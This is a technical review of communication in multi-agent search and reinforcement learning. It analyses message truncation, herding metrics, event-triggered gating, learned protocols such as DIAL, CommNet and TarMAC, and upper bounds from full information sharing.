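Agents may name different cells at the start, depending on how the program breaks the thousands of ties in their beliefs. Their lists will overlap heavily from the first step if it takes tied cells in a fixed order, but overlap will take longer to develop if it chooses at random. Agents also move during real episodes, and one that reaches a favoured cell and finds it empty lowers that cell's probability. In the simulation, C1 and C2 teams converged within the first 50 to 75 steps, which is enough time for many rounds of doubling.

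The amplification disappears if agents send complete beliefs. If everyone holds the same belief b and reports all of it, the receiver computes b(c) + Σⱼ wⱼ b(c) = 2b(c) for every cell, and rescaling gives b(c) again. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls this property unanimity, meaning that when all agents hold the same distribution, the pooling rule returns that distribution. The additive rule satisfies unanimity for complete beliefs but not for truncated ones, because the receiver treats every cell the sender left out as if the sender had given it zero probability. The harm that Farr and colleagues attribute to frequent messages may therefore also depend on truncation, since frequency determines how many times the doubling is repeated, and the doubling only distorts beliefs when they are truncated.

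Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing*, consider a network whose agents keep making observations but tell each other only the probability they assign to one hypothesis. Receivers divide the remaining probability evenly among the other hypotheses. If the shared hypothesis is true, the agents learn that it is. If it is false but close enough to the truth, the network can come to believe it. In *Social Opinion Formation and Decision Making Under Communication Trends* (2022), receivers instead fill in the missing probabilities from their own beliefs. The network can then never settle completely on a falsehood, but sharing only the probability of the true hypothesis no longer guarantees that it learns the truth.

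Either method would stop the doubling in the grid example. Dividing the unreported probability evenly over the other 2,495 cells restores the uniform belief, and so does filling those cells with the receiver's own values. A designer could therefore test the role of truncation without sending more data, by changing only how the receiver interprets unreported cells.

The additive rule also matters here. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) links covariance intersection, the model for these weights, to logarithmic pooling, which multiplies beliefs instead of adding them. A multiplicative rule cannot treat unmentioned cells as zero, because one message would then permanently rule out 2,495 cells. The designer would have to decide what value to give them instead.

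A list of the five most probable cells also omits where the target is not, which is nearly all an agent learns before a discovery. A teammate may therefore search the same cells again. In *Distributed Inference with Sparse and Quantized Communication* (2020), agents learn by eliminating false hypotheses, and an agent broadcasts its belief in a hypothesis only when that belief has fallen sufficiently since its last broadcast about it. A comparable message in the grid search would list newly cleared cells. If such messages did better than the five-cell summary at the same size and frequency, the difference would show how much of C2's trouble comes from its content.

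### What the herding label counts

An episode counts as MEH if it fails with a mean JSD below 0.2 nats. Farr and colleagues describe this threshold as 14% of the maximum, but that percentage would match 0.1 nats, a value that appears in one of their figures and in the captions of their detailed tables. The discrepancy has little effect on C1 and C2, because their JSD falls below 0.01 in failed episodes.

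More importantly, the definition does not require agents to be confident of anything, so agents that share the same ignorance can meet it. Suppose two silent agents have each ruled out n cells, with no overlap, and consider all other cells equally likely. Their JSD is n/(2,500 − n) × log 2, which stays below 0.2 nats until n reaches about 560. Two agents that had each searched up to 22% of the grid, found nothing and run out of time would therefore count as a herd, although neither had influenced the other. Farr and colleagues notice a related problem in their larger grids, where silent agents' JSD falls because most of the grid remains unvisited. In their figure on grid size, they set the MEH rate of silent teams to zero, reasoning that agents without communication cannot herd. That is consistent with a reasonable meaning of "herding", but the formula does not require communication.

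The accuracy measure does not settle the question either. In failed episodes, the communicating agents give the true cell a probability below 0.001, close to the 0.0004 of a uniform belief. A team that has learned nothing would produce such a value, but so would a team nearly certain of a wrong cell. The entropy of the agents' beliefs at the end of failed episodes would distinguish these cases. The simulation computes this entropy at every step because the weights depend on it, but the results tables do not list it.

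Shared ignorance, however, probably does not explain the low JSD in C1 and C2. By the formula above, it could produce a JSD of 0.01 only if two agents had each ruled out no more than about 36 cells of their own, and agents that start in different corners see that many within about ten steps. Because their messages do not convey which cells they have cleared, their beliefs can stay this close only if fusion has moved most of the probability onto the cells they name to each other. In failed C3 teams, JSD instead rises over the episode, as expected of agents that search separate areas and run out of time.

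The reported rates also use two different denominators. The main table gives MEH as a share of failures, which makes C2 (0.990) look slightly worse than C1 (0.963). Farr and colleagues conclude that frequent belief messages improve success while "paradoxically worsening epistemic health". But C2 fails less often than C1, so about 36% of all C2 episodes end in MEH, compared with about 59% for C1. The figure for C3 is about 2%. An operator who cares how often a team goes wrong together would prefer C2 to C1 on this count too.

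The results for different grid sizes give MEH as a share of all episodes. Farr and colleagues ran the protocols on four grids, with three agents required and 50, 200, 350 and 500 steps respectively. The last column of the table converts C3's rates into shares of its failures.

| Grid | C2 success | C2 MEH, share of episodes | C3 success | C3 MEH, share of episodes | C3 MEH, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
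| 25 × 25 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.677 | 0.079 | 0.24 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.660 | 0.340 | 0.705 | 0.024 | 0.08 |
| 75 × 75 | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.615 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.451 | 0.549 | 0.582 | 0.035 | 0.08 |

In every row, the MEH rate for both C1 and C2 equals one minus the success rate. All their failures count as MEH, so the rate adds no information beyond the success rate. The gap in MEH rate between C2 and C3 widens from 0.249 on the smallest grid to 0.514 on the largest, which Farr and colleagues take as a sign that premature agreement does more damage in larger spaces. But agents can also search less of the two largest grids. One agent can inspect at most 40% of the two smaller grids, 31% of the third and 25% of the largest. That alone would make failures more common, as it did for C3 and for silent teams. C3's advantage in success rate is a better guide to what the gate contributes.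 It grows from half a percentage point on the smallest grid to 13 points on the largest, although the tighter search limits could account for some of that as well.

### Sending rarely or sending at the right moment

C2 and C3 differ only in the gate, which both makes messages rare and determines when they are sent. None of the 108 conditions separates these two effects, which would take a team that sends the five-cell summary equally rarely but at fixed or random times.

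Packet loss comes closest, because it removes messages more or less at random. At the highest loss rate, C2 loses about three quarters of its messages. Its success rate for two agents was 64.2% without loss and 64.5% with it, and 98% of its failures still counted as MEH. Removing that share of messages at random evidently does not help C2. However, about 370 messages per episode still arrived, many times more than C3 sends, so the comparison does not show what would happen at C3's rate.

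Farr and colleagues also varied the gate's threshold, with three agents required. Without a gate, the team sent about 1,605 messages and succeeded in 62.9% of episodes, and all its failures counted as MEH. A threshold of 0.05 nats cut the messages to 51 but left success about the same, at 61.5%, and 63% of failures still counted as MEH. At 0.20 nats, the team sent 23 messages and succeeded in 69.5% of episodes, and the MEH share fell to 9%. Success kept rising up to a threshold of 0.35 nats. Cutting about 1,550 messages did not help the team find the target, but cutting another 28 did. This suggests that the number of messages alone explains the results poorly, and that messages sent after small changes in belief did much of the harm.

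Research on control systems gives reason to run the missing comparison. Engineers call communication event-triggered if an agent transmits when some quantity has changed enough, and time-triggered if it transmits at fixed intervals. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2017), a survey that Farr and colleagues cite, notes that in many cases event triggers consistently do better in simulations, but that guarantees of their benefit over periodic sending are "conspicuously missing". In a simulated example in *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015), event triggers cut communication by roughly 80% before the error increased noticeably. Slow periodic sending was better at very low rates, however, and C3 operates at about 1% of full communication.

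Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, prove that an event trigger can do worse than a fixed schedule even when the network is perfect. Their agents drift at random and try to stay together, and each transmission lets the whole team return to a common point. They compare transmitting at fixed intervals with transmitting as soon as an agent has drifted a set distance, at the same average rate. Beyond a certain number of agents, fixed intervals keep the team closer together, whatever the trigger distance. The theorem does not establish whether a team of four would be above or below that number. It also defines success as agreement, which can be harmful in the grid search. But it shows that a gate's advantage over a clock at the same rate has to be demonstrated.

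In the grid search, the gate would probably keep part of its advantage. Each C3 agent broadcasts only once or twice per episode. If it did so at fixed times, teammates might not learn of a discovery for dozens of steps and would then have less time to cross the grid. Timing probably matters less for the low MEH rate, because agents that exchange six broadcasts in total have little opportunity to pull each other towards a wrong cell. A fixed schedule might therefore match C3 on herding but find the target less often. That result would mean that the gate's timing helps the team find the target, while the small number of broadcasts prevents herding.

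The gate responds to any change of 0.20 nats in an agent's entropy, whether an observation or a message caused it. When one agent finds the target and reports it, its teammates' entropy also falls, and they may broadcast what they have just been told. This repetition is harmless because the report is true. With unreliable sensors, agents would repeat a false alarm in the same way, and it would look as though several of them had confirmed it. The gate in *Distributed Inference with Sparse and Quantized Communication* partly guards against this, because an agent compares its belief with both its own last broadcast and the neighbour's, and transmits only if it has something sufficiently new for that neighbour.

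### A grid search with complete beliefs and noisy sensors

A later experiment, *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (Abdelnaby and Leahy, 2026), combined complete beliefs with noisy sensors. It simulated teams of two or three agents on grids from 10 × 10 to 100 × 100. Each agent observes only the cell it occupies. Its sensor reports a target in 10% of looks at an empty cell and misses the target in 20% of looks at the cell containing it. The agents begin with a rough idea of where the target was last seen, and the target may stay still or move. They can communicate only at random times, on average once every 5 to 200 steps, depending on the condition.

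At each contact, the agents can merge their complete beliefs into a weighted average. For each cell, the average gives more weight to agents that have visited that cell more often. The agents merge only if their average entropy is below 60% of its maximum, so they keep separate beliefs while they are still exploring. This gate depends on the level of entropy rather than its change. The main measure is the probability that the agents assign to the true cell, averaged over all steps and trials.

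With 12,960 trials per method, the gate alone made almost no difference. Mean belief in the true cell was 0.218 without it and 0.225 with it (p = 0.058), and the success rates were 86.2% and 86.8% (p = 0.158). Neither difference was statistically significant. Results improved clearly only when the agents also changed how they moved. While exploring, they chose steps expected to reduce their uncertainty, and once their entropy was low enough, they switched to steps likely to detect the target. This version reached a mean belief of 0.300 and a success rate of 88.2%.

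The frequency of contact also mattered little. When the average interval between contacts rose from 5 to 200 steps, the gated method without the change in movement fell from 0.229 to 0.221, while a plain average of the agents' beliefs at every contact improved from 0.179 to 0.200. Abdelnaby and Leahy interpret this improvement as a sign that frequent merging causes premature agreement, the effect Farr and colleagues describe. However, the gain was only 0.021 even though contact was forty times rarer.

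Abdelnaby and Leahy also tested a reference team that pooled all observations at every step, on a subset of the conditions in which the target was stationary or patrolled a fixed route. This team found the target in 95.4% of trials, compared with 93.8% for the best gated method, 92.6% for the gate alone and 91.1% for ungated merging. But the best gated method had a higher mean belief in the true cell, at 0.593 against 0.552. They attribute this to combining the gate with the switch in movement, since the gate alone scored only 0.412, and they leave a full account of how the two interact to future work.

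These results fit the idea that frequent communication is harmful mainly when the messages are truncated, but they do not prove it, because the two simulations also differ in their sensors, starting beliefs, team sizes and kinds of gate. How the agents move may matter as much as truncation. Greedy agents that share a belief all walk to the same cell, whereas Abdelnaby and Leahy's planner plans several steps ahead and, after the switch, penalises agents for choosing the same cell. Running the original grid search with complete and truncated beliefs, each with and without the gate, would show how much of the gate's benefit depends on truncation. Repeating those four conditions with a better planner would show how much depends on movement.

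## How protocols are learned from task reward

Farr and colleagues fixed every protocol in the grid search before the first episode. In most learned protocols, training adjusts the parameters of a neural network that produces the messages. Before 2016, researchers had trained agents to communicate on very small problems, using tables of message values or evolutionary search. The deep-learning methods that followed differ mainly in what a sender learns from a receiver's mistakes.

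Most methods that learn protocols from task reward use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, one algorithm has access to everything the agents observe, send and do. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives. This suits robots that engineers can train together in a simulator and then deploy separately.

### Messages as actions and as network connections

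Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two methods that researchers still use as baselines. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is an action like any other. Q(h, m) is an agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it sends message m after history h. The agent usually sends the message with the highest estimate, sometimes picks one at random, and then corrects the estimate:

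Q(h, m) ← Q(h, m) + α × (r + γ max Q(h′, m′) − Q(h, m)).

Here α is the learning rate, r is the team's reward, h′ is the next history, and the maximum runs over the next messages m′. The receiver's error does not appear in this formula, so if a sender correctly reports the target's location and the receiver misreads the report, the low reward still lowers the sender's estimate for that message.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) treats the message as a connection between the two agents' networks. During training, the sender outputs a real number m and the receiver gets

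m̂ = logistic(m + noise),

a value between 0 and 1. After training, the channel carries a single bit, which is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. The training version is smooth, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in m would have changed the receiver's squared error δ². It then moves the sender's parameters θ in the direction

−(∂δ²/∂m̂) × (∂m̂/∂m) × (∂m/∂θ).

Since δ is the receiver's error in predicting reward, the sender learns to send whatever makes those predictions more accurate. The noise prepares the agents for the one-bit channel. Without it, they could encode many bits in the decimals of m, which rounding would erase. With enough noise, only very high and very low values of m remain distinguishable, and rounding preserves that difference.

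Foerster and colleagues use a small game to explain why the gradient helps. Agents 1 and 2 each see a random bit, s₁ and s₂. Agent 1 sends a message, agent 2 picks an action a of 0 or 1, and the reward is +1 if s₁ + s₂ + a is even and −1 if it is odd. As long as agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's average reward is zero whatever message it sends, so it has nothing to learn from under RIAL.

Under DIAL, a chance pattern in the outputs of agent 2's untrained network is enough to start learning. Suppose the network happens to predict a reward of 0.01m when s₂ + a is even and −0.01m when it is odd. Raising m then brings both predictions closer to the true rewards if s₁ is 0, and lowering m does so if s₁ is 1. The gradient therefore pushes agent 1 to send high values for 0 and low values for 1. If the signs of the predictions had been reversed, agent 1 would have learned the reverse code, which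 works equally well.

In the experiments, DIAL's advantage also depended on parameter sharing, in which all agents use copies of one network. One task was a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch. In the version with four prisoners, where each has 4^88,572 possible policies, DIAL with shared parameters learned fastest, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL. In another task, two agents had to tell each other a handwritten digit one bit at a time. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn the task.

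### Averages, gates and attention

CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) present in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, drops the discrete channel altogether. Each agent j has a hidden state hⱼ, a vector that summarises its situation. It broadcasts this vector and receives the average of the others':

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ j,

hⱼ ← f(hⱼ, cⱼ),

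where J is the number of agents and f is a learned network. The whole team is in effect one large network, so a receiver's error flows back to every sender. However, each sender gets the same correction, 1/(J − 1) of the gradient at cⱼ, whether its message was the useful one or not. The average also carries no record of where information came from, so agents may double-count evidence unless training teaches them not to.

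In a simulated traffic junction, the best version of CommNet had collisions in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 8.4% for agents that learned to send discrete symbols through reinforcement learning and 9.4% for agents that couldn't communicate. In another test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers. CommNet teams trained on reward covered 94% of the levers, while teams that couldn't communicate covered 59%. That baseline was weak, since agents pulling levers at random would have covered 67%.

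Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate to this design and called the result IC3Net. Each agent k also outputs gₖ, which is 1 if it transmits and 0 if it stays silent:

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) C Σ gₖhₖ, summed over all k ≠ j,

where C is a learned matrix. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so the gate learns through REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a decision more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. The receiver's error therefore still corrects the content of a message, but it doesn't tell the sender whether it should have transmitted. When the gate is shut, the content gets no correction from the receivers either.

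IC3Net also gives each agent its own reward to handle competition. In a game where predators search for a stationary prey, competing predators communicated while searching and stopped once they had reached it. When the predators benefited from each other's success, they communicated almost all the time, and Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in such tasks. Sending messages carried no penalty, so the reward gave the agents little reason to develop sparse messages like those of C3.

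*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a hand-designed one. Each agent computes a "belief" over eight categories, and agent i transmits to agent j only if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their previous beliefs exceeds a threshold. On a 20 × 20 grid, the best of four thresholds had a success rate of 42%, compared with 31% for the learned gate. On a 10 × 10 grid, the learned gate did slightly better than every threshold. Each setting had only five training runs, so these results are weak evidence for either kind of gate.

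The new gate is also less transparent than it appears. The eight categories have no assigned meaning, because training shapes them only through the reward. To apply the rule, an agent needs its teammate's belief, which the teammate would have to send. Kaman also writes that all agents communicate at the first step because their beliefs are identical, but identical beliefs have zero divergence, which would keep the gate shut.

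TarMAC, from Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), replaces the plain average with attention. Each sender i broadcasts a signature kᵢ, which describes who the message is for, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content. Each receiver j produces a query qⱼ and weights the messages by how well their signatures match it:

αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qⱼ · kₙ / √d),

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢvᵢ,

where d is the length of a signature. A receiver's error now reaches each sender in proportion to αⱼᵢ, so most of the correction goes to the senders that the receiver attended to. The gradient also adjusts the signatures and queries, which teaches the agents whom to attend to. During training, a central critic, a network with access to every agent's hidden state and action, estimates how good the team's joint action was. It has no role once training ends.

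TarMAC's attention weights always sum to one, so giving one message more weight leaves less for the others, though an agent can also attend to its own message. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments, and that a version that scored each message separately did better. Among later systems, SchedNet learns which agents may broadcast at each step, and MAGIC learns a directed graph of who talks to whom. Zhang and colleagues fit all these designs into one template, in which agents encode a message, select links and aggregate the messages they receive, possibly over several rounds before they act.

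### Limiting bandwidth

Continuous vectors make large messages. At four bytes per number, a TarMAC message with a 16-number signature and a 32-number value takes 192 bytes, and a 50-number hidden state in CommNet's traffic experiment takes 200 bytes. C2's summary takes 35 bytes. Several methods make learned messages smaller, but they limit different quantities.

Vector quantisation limits messages to a learned codebook of K vectors. The sender transmits only the index of the vector nearest to its output, which takes log₂ K bits. Rounding to the nearest vector has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but, in the backward pass, gives the sender the receiver's gradient as if no rounding had happened. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared such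 methods using the same DIAL-style training for each, with a separate small network for messages. According to Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, the comparison found that some methods fail entirely in some environments.

An information bottleneck limits how much a message reveals about the sender's hidden state. The agents maximise

expected reward − β I(H; M),

where I(H; M) is the mutual information between the hidden state H and the message M, and β sets its price. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) approximates this term by comparing the distribution of messages with a fixed Gaussian, and a narrower Gaussian forces the agents to send messages with lower entropy. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combines the bottleneck with a codebook and reports a success rate of 38.75%,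 against 13.75% for agents that could not communicate.

A penalty per message instead limits how often agents send messages. If each message incurs a penalty of λ, an agent gains from sending one only when it raises the expected team reward by more than λ. Zhang and colleagues add terms to the training loss that favour low-entropy messages and differences between the agents' messages. A designer chooses β, λ and the size of the codebook, so the communication rate depends partly on hand-written rules even when the content of the messages is learned.

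How researchers count bits also affects comparisons. Chauhan and Bera calculate each sender's rate from the alphabet available to it, not from the entropy of its messages. Under an entropy-based count, a sender that always sent the same symbol would have a rate of zero and look highly efficient.

### The joint exploration problem

Agents must learn to send and interpret messages at the same time, because neither skill earns reward without the other. They would rarely do so by chance, even in a small signalling game with four equally likely meanings and four symbols, in which the receiver has to name the meaning. A deterministic sender assigns a symbol to each meaning, and a deterministic receiver assigns a meaning to each symbol. Each can do this in 4⁴ = 256 ways, so there are 65,536 possible sender-receiver pairs.

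A pair is perfect only if the sender uses a different symbol for each meaning and the receiver maps each symbol back to its meaning. With four meanings and four symbols, there are 4! = 24 such senders, each with one matching receiver, so 24 of the 65,536 possible pairs are perfect, or about one in 2,731. With eight meanings and eight symbols, the fraction falls to about one in 7 billion.

Learning is faster than blind guessing because partly correct codes also earn reward. But agents can get stuck on a partly correct code that neither can improve alone. Suppose the sender uses symbols 1, 2 and 3 for the first three meanings and symbol 3 again for the fourth. The receiver reads symbols 1, 2 and 3 as the first three meanings, and would read symbol 4 as the first meaning. The pair is right 75% of the time. If only the sender changes, using symbol 4 for the fourth meaning, the receiver still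 gets it wrong. Changing only how the receiver reads symbol 4 has no effect, because the sender never uses that symbol.

Agents can also get stuck before they communicate at all. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a task has one best policy without communication, a slight regularity in the sender's messages does not give the receiver a reason to listen. Suppose the receiver must name which of four meanings the sender has, and the first has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. A receiver that ignores the channel always names the first and is right 70% of the time. It should switch to the second meaning on hearing symbol 2 only if the sender is more than seven times as likely to send that symbol for the second meaning as for the first. Until the code is that reliable, the receiver does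 best to ignore it, so the sender gets no reward for improving it. Many training algorithms also reward random behaviour to encourage exploration, which pushes the sender back towards random messages.

Chauhan and Bera studied the problem with simulated robots, using 25 training runs per method. In one task, an aerial robot sees which of four sectors contains a goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there, so the messages need to convey four meanings. With four symbols, RIAL succeeded in 99.8% of episodes and DIAL with vector quantisation in 98.3%, so a small set of perfect codes does not by itself prevent learning.

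In a harder task, two robot arms hold the same bar and only one can see the target. Agents using the same DIAL channel succeeded in 56% of episodes, which was not significantly better than the 49% for silent agents. Agents trained with RIAL reached 69%. When Chauhan and Bera started training from a receiver that had already learned to read a hand-designed sender's messages, the DIAL agents reached 86%. The channel was therefore wide enough, and the agents could use a good code but usually failed to discover one. This may be because the arms could already succeed about half the time without messages, which would make an unreliable code less worth reading, as in the example with the 70% meaning.

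### Giving one agent a head start

Eccles and colleagues try to break the deadlock by making one side of the channel active before the other has learned to use it. Their signalling bias adds this loss for the sender:

L = −λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H*)².

H(m) is the entropy of the sender's messages overall, and H(m | x) is their entropy given the sender's history x. The loss is low if the sender uses all its symbols about equally often but chooses fairly predictably in each situation. The target for H(m | x), H*, is typically half the maximum entropy. Pushing H(m | x) to zero would maximise the information in the messages, but training that way led to poor solutions.

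Their listening bias rewards the receiver for acting differently because of what it has heard. It compares the probability π of each action a with the probability when the messages are removed from the receiver's history:

L = −Σ |π(a | x) − π(a | x without messages)|.

Neither loss specifies a useful code. With four symbols, a sender that satisfies the signalling bias can use any of the 24 one-to-one codes. But once the sender keeps to one code, the receiver can learn each symbol separately, with only four possible meanings to try for each.

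Eccles and colleagues tested the biases with 50 runs per setting. In the first task, the sender sees one handwritten digit, the receiver sees another, and the receiver must name their sum. In the second, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but only the other can reach it. The table gives the share of runs that beat what agents achieved without communication.

| Bias | Summing digits | Treasure hunt |
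|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The biases led the agents to use the channel, but the agents did not always learn the best code. In a typical treasure-hunt run with both biases, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver produced no significant gain in either task, perhaps because a sender can influence a receiver without conveying anything about what it sees.

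*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the signalling bias to continuous messages. In the aerial-robot task, where plain methods already worked, the biases did not help. Chauhan and Bera measured a 93% success rate with them, slightly below that of their own DIAL channel.

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, take the sender's code away from the reward almost entirely. Each agent learns to compress its observation into a short discrete message from which a decoder can reconstruct the features of the observation. It minimises

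‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²,

where φ(o) is the feature vector for observation o and φ̂(o) is its reconstruction. The agent broadcasts the compressed message, and the receivers learn from reward how to respond. The sender thus has a consistent code whether or not anyone is reading it, and the agents do not need to exchange gradients. In a game in which two agents had to tell each other what kind of image they saw, agents that learned to communicate by reinforcement scored close to random guessing, even with the two biases of Eccles and colleagues. Lin and colleagues report that autoencoder messages consistently beat such baselines across their tasks.

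A message that describes what the sender sees may omit what the receiver needs. Chauhan and Bera prove that the best message under a bit limit depends on how much better some of the receiver's actions are than others. In their tests, codes that reconstructed the state lost 47% of the value of communication at the same bit rate, and needed roughly twice as many bits to recover it.

### What the reward leaves open

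The game with four meanings has 24 perfect codes, and the reward gives no reason to prefer any of them. This holds for any learned code whose symbols all cost the same and pass through the channel equally well. If s is the sender's rule, r the receiver's and π any permutation of the symbols, then

J(s, r) = J(π ∘ s, r ∘ π⁻¹),

where J is the expected reward. The sender permutes the symbols, the receiver undoes the permutation, and every action stays the same. An alphabet of 16 symbols has about 21 trillion such relabellings. Continuous channels have infinitely many equivalents, because a sender can multiply its message by any invertible matrix if the receiver multiplies by the inverse. Random starting parameters and random exploration determine which version a team learns, so two teams trained separately will usually speak different languages.

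Designers can break the symmetry between symbols. If sending some symbols carries a larger penalty, for example, agents earn more reward by using the least penalised ones for frequent meanings. Without such differences, messages affect reward only through the agents' actions. Messages that help the receiver choose better actions increase the reward, and information that the receiver ignores has no effect on it. Chauhan and Bera prove that under certain conditions, including a tight bit limit and sufficiently varied tasks, the best protocols are identical except for relabelling. Even then, the labels may change with the context, and the proof does not apply to agents that have learned a code that is adequate but not optimal.

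The reward also does not determine whether a message is a report or an instruction. In the grid search, "the target is in this cell" and "walk to this cell" earn the same reward if they send the receiver to the same place. The reward does not require a sender to convey how much evidence it has or whether that evidence came from a teammate. Agents will learn to include this information only if omitting it lowers the team's reward and they discover a code for it.

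## Whether learned protocols are an upper bound on performance

A trained protocol's score proves that a team can do at least that well, but another protocol, learned or hand-designed, might do better. Farr and colleagues nevertheless propose learned protocols as an upper bound for benchmarking hand-designed ones. A theorem about sharing information, rather than training, provides a true upper bound.

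### The bound set by full sharing

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, consider a team whose agents can send each other complete observations without penalty. They prove that no protocol earns the team more reward than one in which every agent sends everything it observes at every step, provided that the agents then choose the best actions given what they know.

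The proof works by imitation. Suppose some other protocol, which may omit information or include lies, earns the team an expected reward of K. If the agents instead share everything, each one knows what all its teammates have observed. Each agent also knows the rules of the other protocol, so it can work out which messages it would have received under that protocol and which action it would have taken in response. If every agent takes that action, the team behaves exactly as it would under the other protocol and earns the same expected reward. A team that shares everything can imitate any other team in this way, so its best policy earns at least as much. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, also state that exchanging local observations is enough for optimal control when agents can send messages directly.

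The result puts trained protocols in their place:

V_learned(R) ≤ V*(R) ≤ V*(full sharing).

V_learned(R) is the expected reward of a learned protocol that may use R bits per decision, and V*(R) is the highest expected reward any protocol can achieve at that rate. V_learned(R) is a lower bound on V*(R), whereas Farr and colleagues suggest it is an upper bound. The expected reward of a hand-designed protocol at the same rate is also a lower bound. If the learned protocol succeeds in 80% of episodes and the hand-designed one in 90%, the best protocol at that rate succeeds in at least 90%, and the learned score doesn't raise that bound.

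Packet loss, delays and bit limits cannot raise a team's performance above V*(full sharing), because a team that receives everything can ignore part of it. In the grid search, however, random packet loss raised the success rate of C1, the protocol that sends best guesses. This could not have happened if the team had made the best use of its information, so the cause must be how the agents fused messages and moved.

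Free communication also makes the best policy easier to compute. Pynadath and Tambe show that it lowers the complexity of the team's problem from nondeterministic exponential time to PSPACE, the same class as planning for one agent with incomplete information. If the agents' combined observations always reveal the whole state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein, in whose model messages may reduce the team's reward, find no such improvement in the worst case.

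### The bound for the grid search

The grid search is too large for general-purpose algorithms to solve exactly, but the grid is so regular that the bound on the success rate can be worked out by hand.

One hand-designed protocol assigns each of the four agents the 25 × 25 quarter of the grid around its own corner. An agent sees a square five cells wide, so it can inspect its quarter by walking along five parallel lanes. It needs 4 steps from the corner to the first lane, 20 steps along each lane and 5 steps for each of the four changes of lane, which makes 124 steps. The four agents walk mirror-image routes. Whoever sees the target broadcasts the target's cell, and everyone walks there. In the worst case, an agent sees the target at step 99 and the farthest teammate needs another 64 steps, so all four arrive by step 163 of 200.

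This team succeeds in every episode, whether two, three or four agents must arrive. The upper bound on the success rate is therefore 100%, and a hand-designed protocol reaches it with one 12-bit broadcast per episode. C3, the best protocol that Farr and colleagues tested, succeeded in 73.4%, 72.3% and 69.8% of episodes respectively. This shortfall comes from the way agents fuse messages and walk greedily towards their most probable cell, not from the channel.

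Speed is also bounded, because no protocol can be faster than agents that know the target's location from the start. With that knowledge, the second agent would arrive after about 41 steps on average, the third after 57 and the fourth after 74. No protocol can get very close to these times, because an agent has to find the target first. C3's successful episodes took 94, 104 and 115 steps.

### Two senders with two bits each

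In most tasks nobody can work out the best policy by hand, so researchers have to compare protocols by experiment. Chauhan and Bera did this with simulated robots in three tasks. In each task, one agent sees a hidden variable with four equally likely values, and its partner has to act on it. Both the hand-designed and the learned sender choose one of four symbols (2 bits) per decision. The hand-designed sender reports the variable's value using a fixed script, while the learned sender has to develop its own code from reward, through a version of DIAL with a four-symbol codebook.

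The three tasks differ in how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other. In the uncoupled task, an aerial robot directs a ground vehicle to one of four sectors. In the partially coupled task, two robot arms hold the same bar by friction. In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles. The table gives mean success rates over 25 training runs per condition, each with a different random seed. The oracle is an unrestricted channel.

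| Task | Oracle | Hand-designed, 2 bits | Learned, 2 bits | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Partially coupled | 98.4% | 93.6% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| Rigidly coupled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

With rigid coupling, the humanoids do not need messages, because each can feel through the box where the other is going. A team without a message channel may therefore still communicate, because one agent's actions change what another observes. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication.

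In the partially coupled task, Chauhan and Bera removed the bar's position, speed and tilt, as well as the partner's hand, from the second arm's observations so that messages would be useful. The hand-designed sender then beat the learned one by 37.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of ±12.5 points. The learned sender's lead over silence was not statistically significant.

RIAL, a better training method, narrowed the gap. It reached 69.1%, significantly better than silence but still 24.5 points below the hand-designed sender. A variant of DIAL that rounds messages during training reached only 48.6%. Chauhan and Bera also gave their own learned channel a central critic, as in TarMAC, and this version succeeded in 53.1% of episodes across 11 runs.

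The runs differed more than the means show. In the partially coupled task, the learned runs form two clusters, one near failure and one near full success. The silent runs form the same two clusters, though a few more of the learned runs are in the upper one. Some teams evidently learned to steer through the bar without useful messages, so a high score in one run does not prove that its protocol worked.

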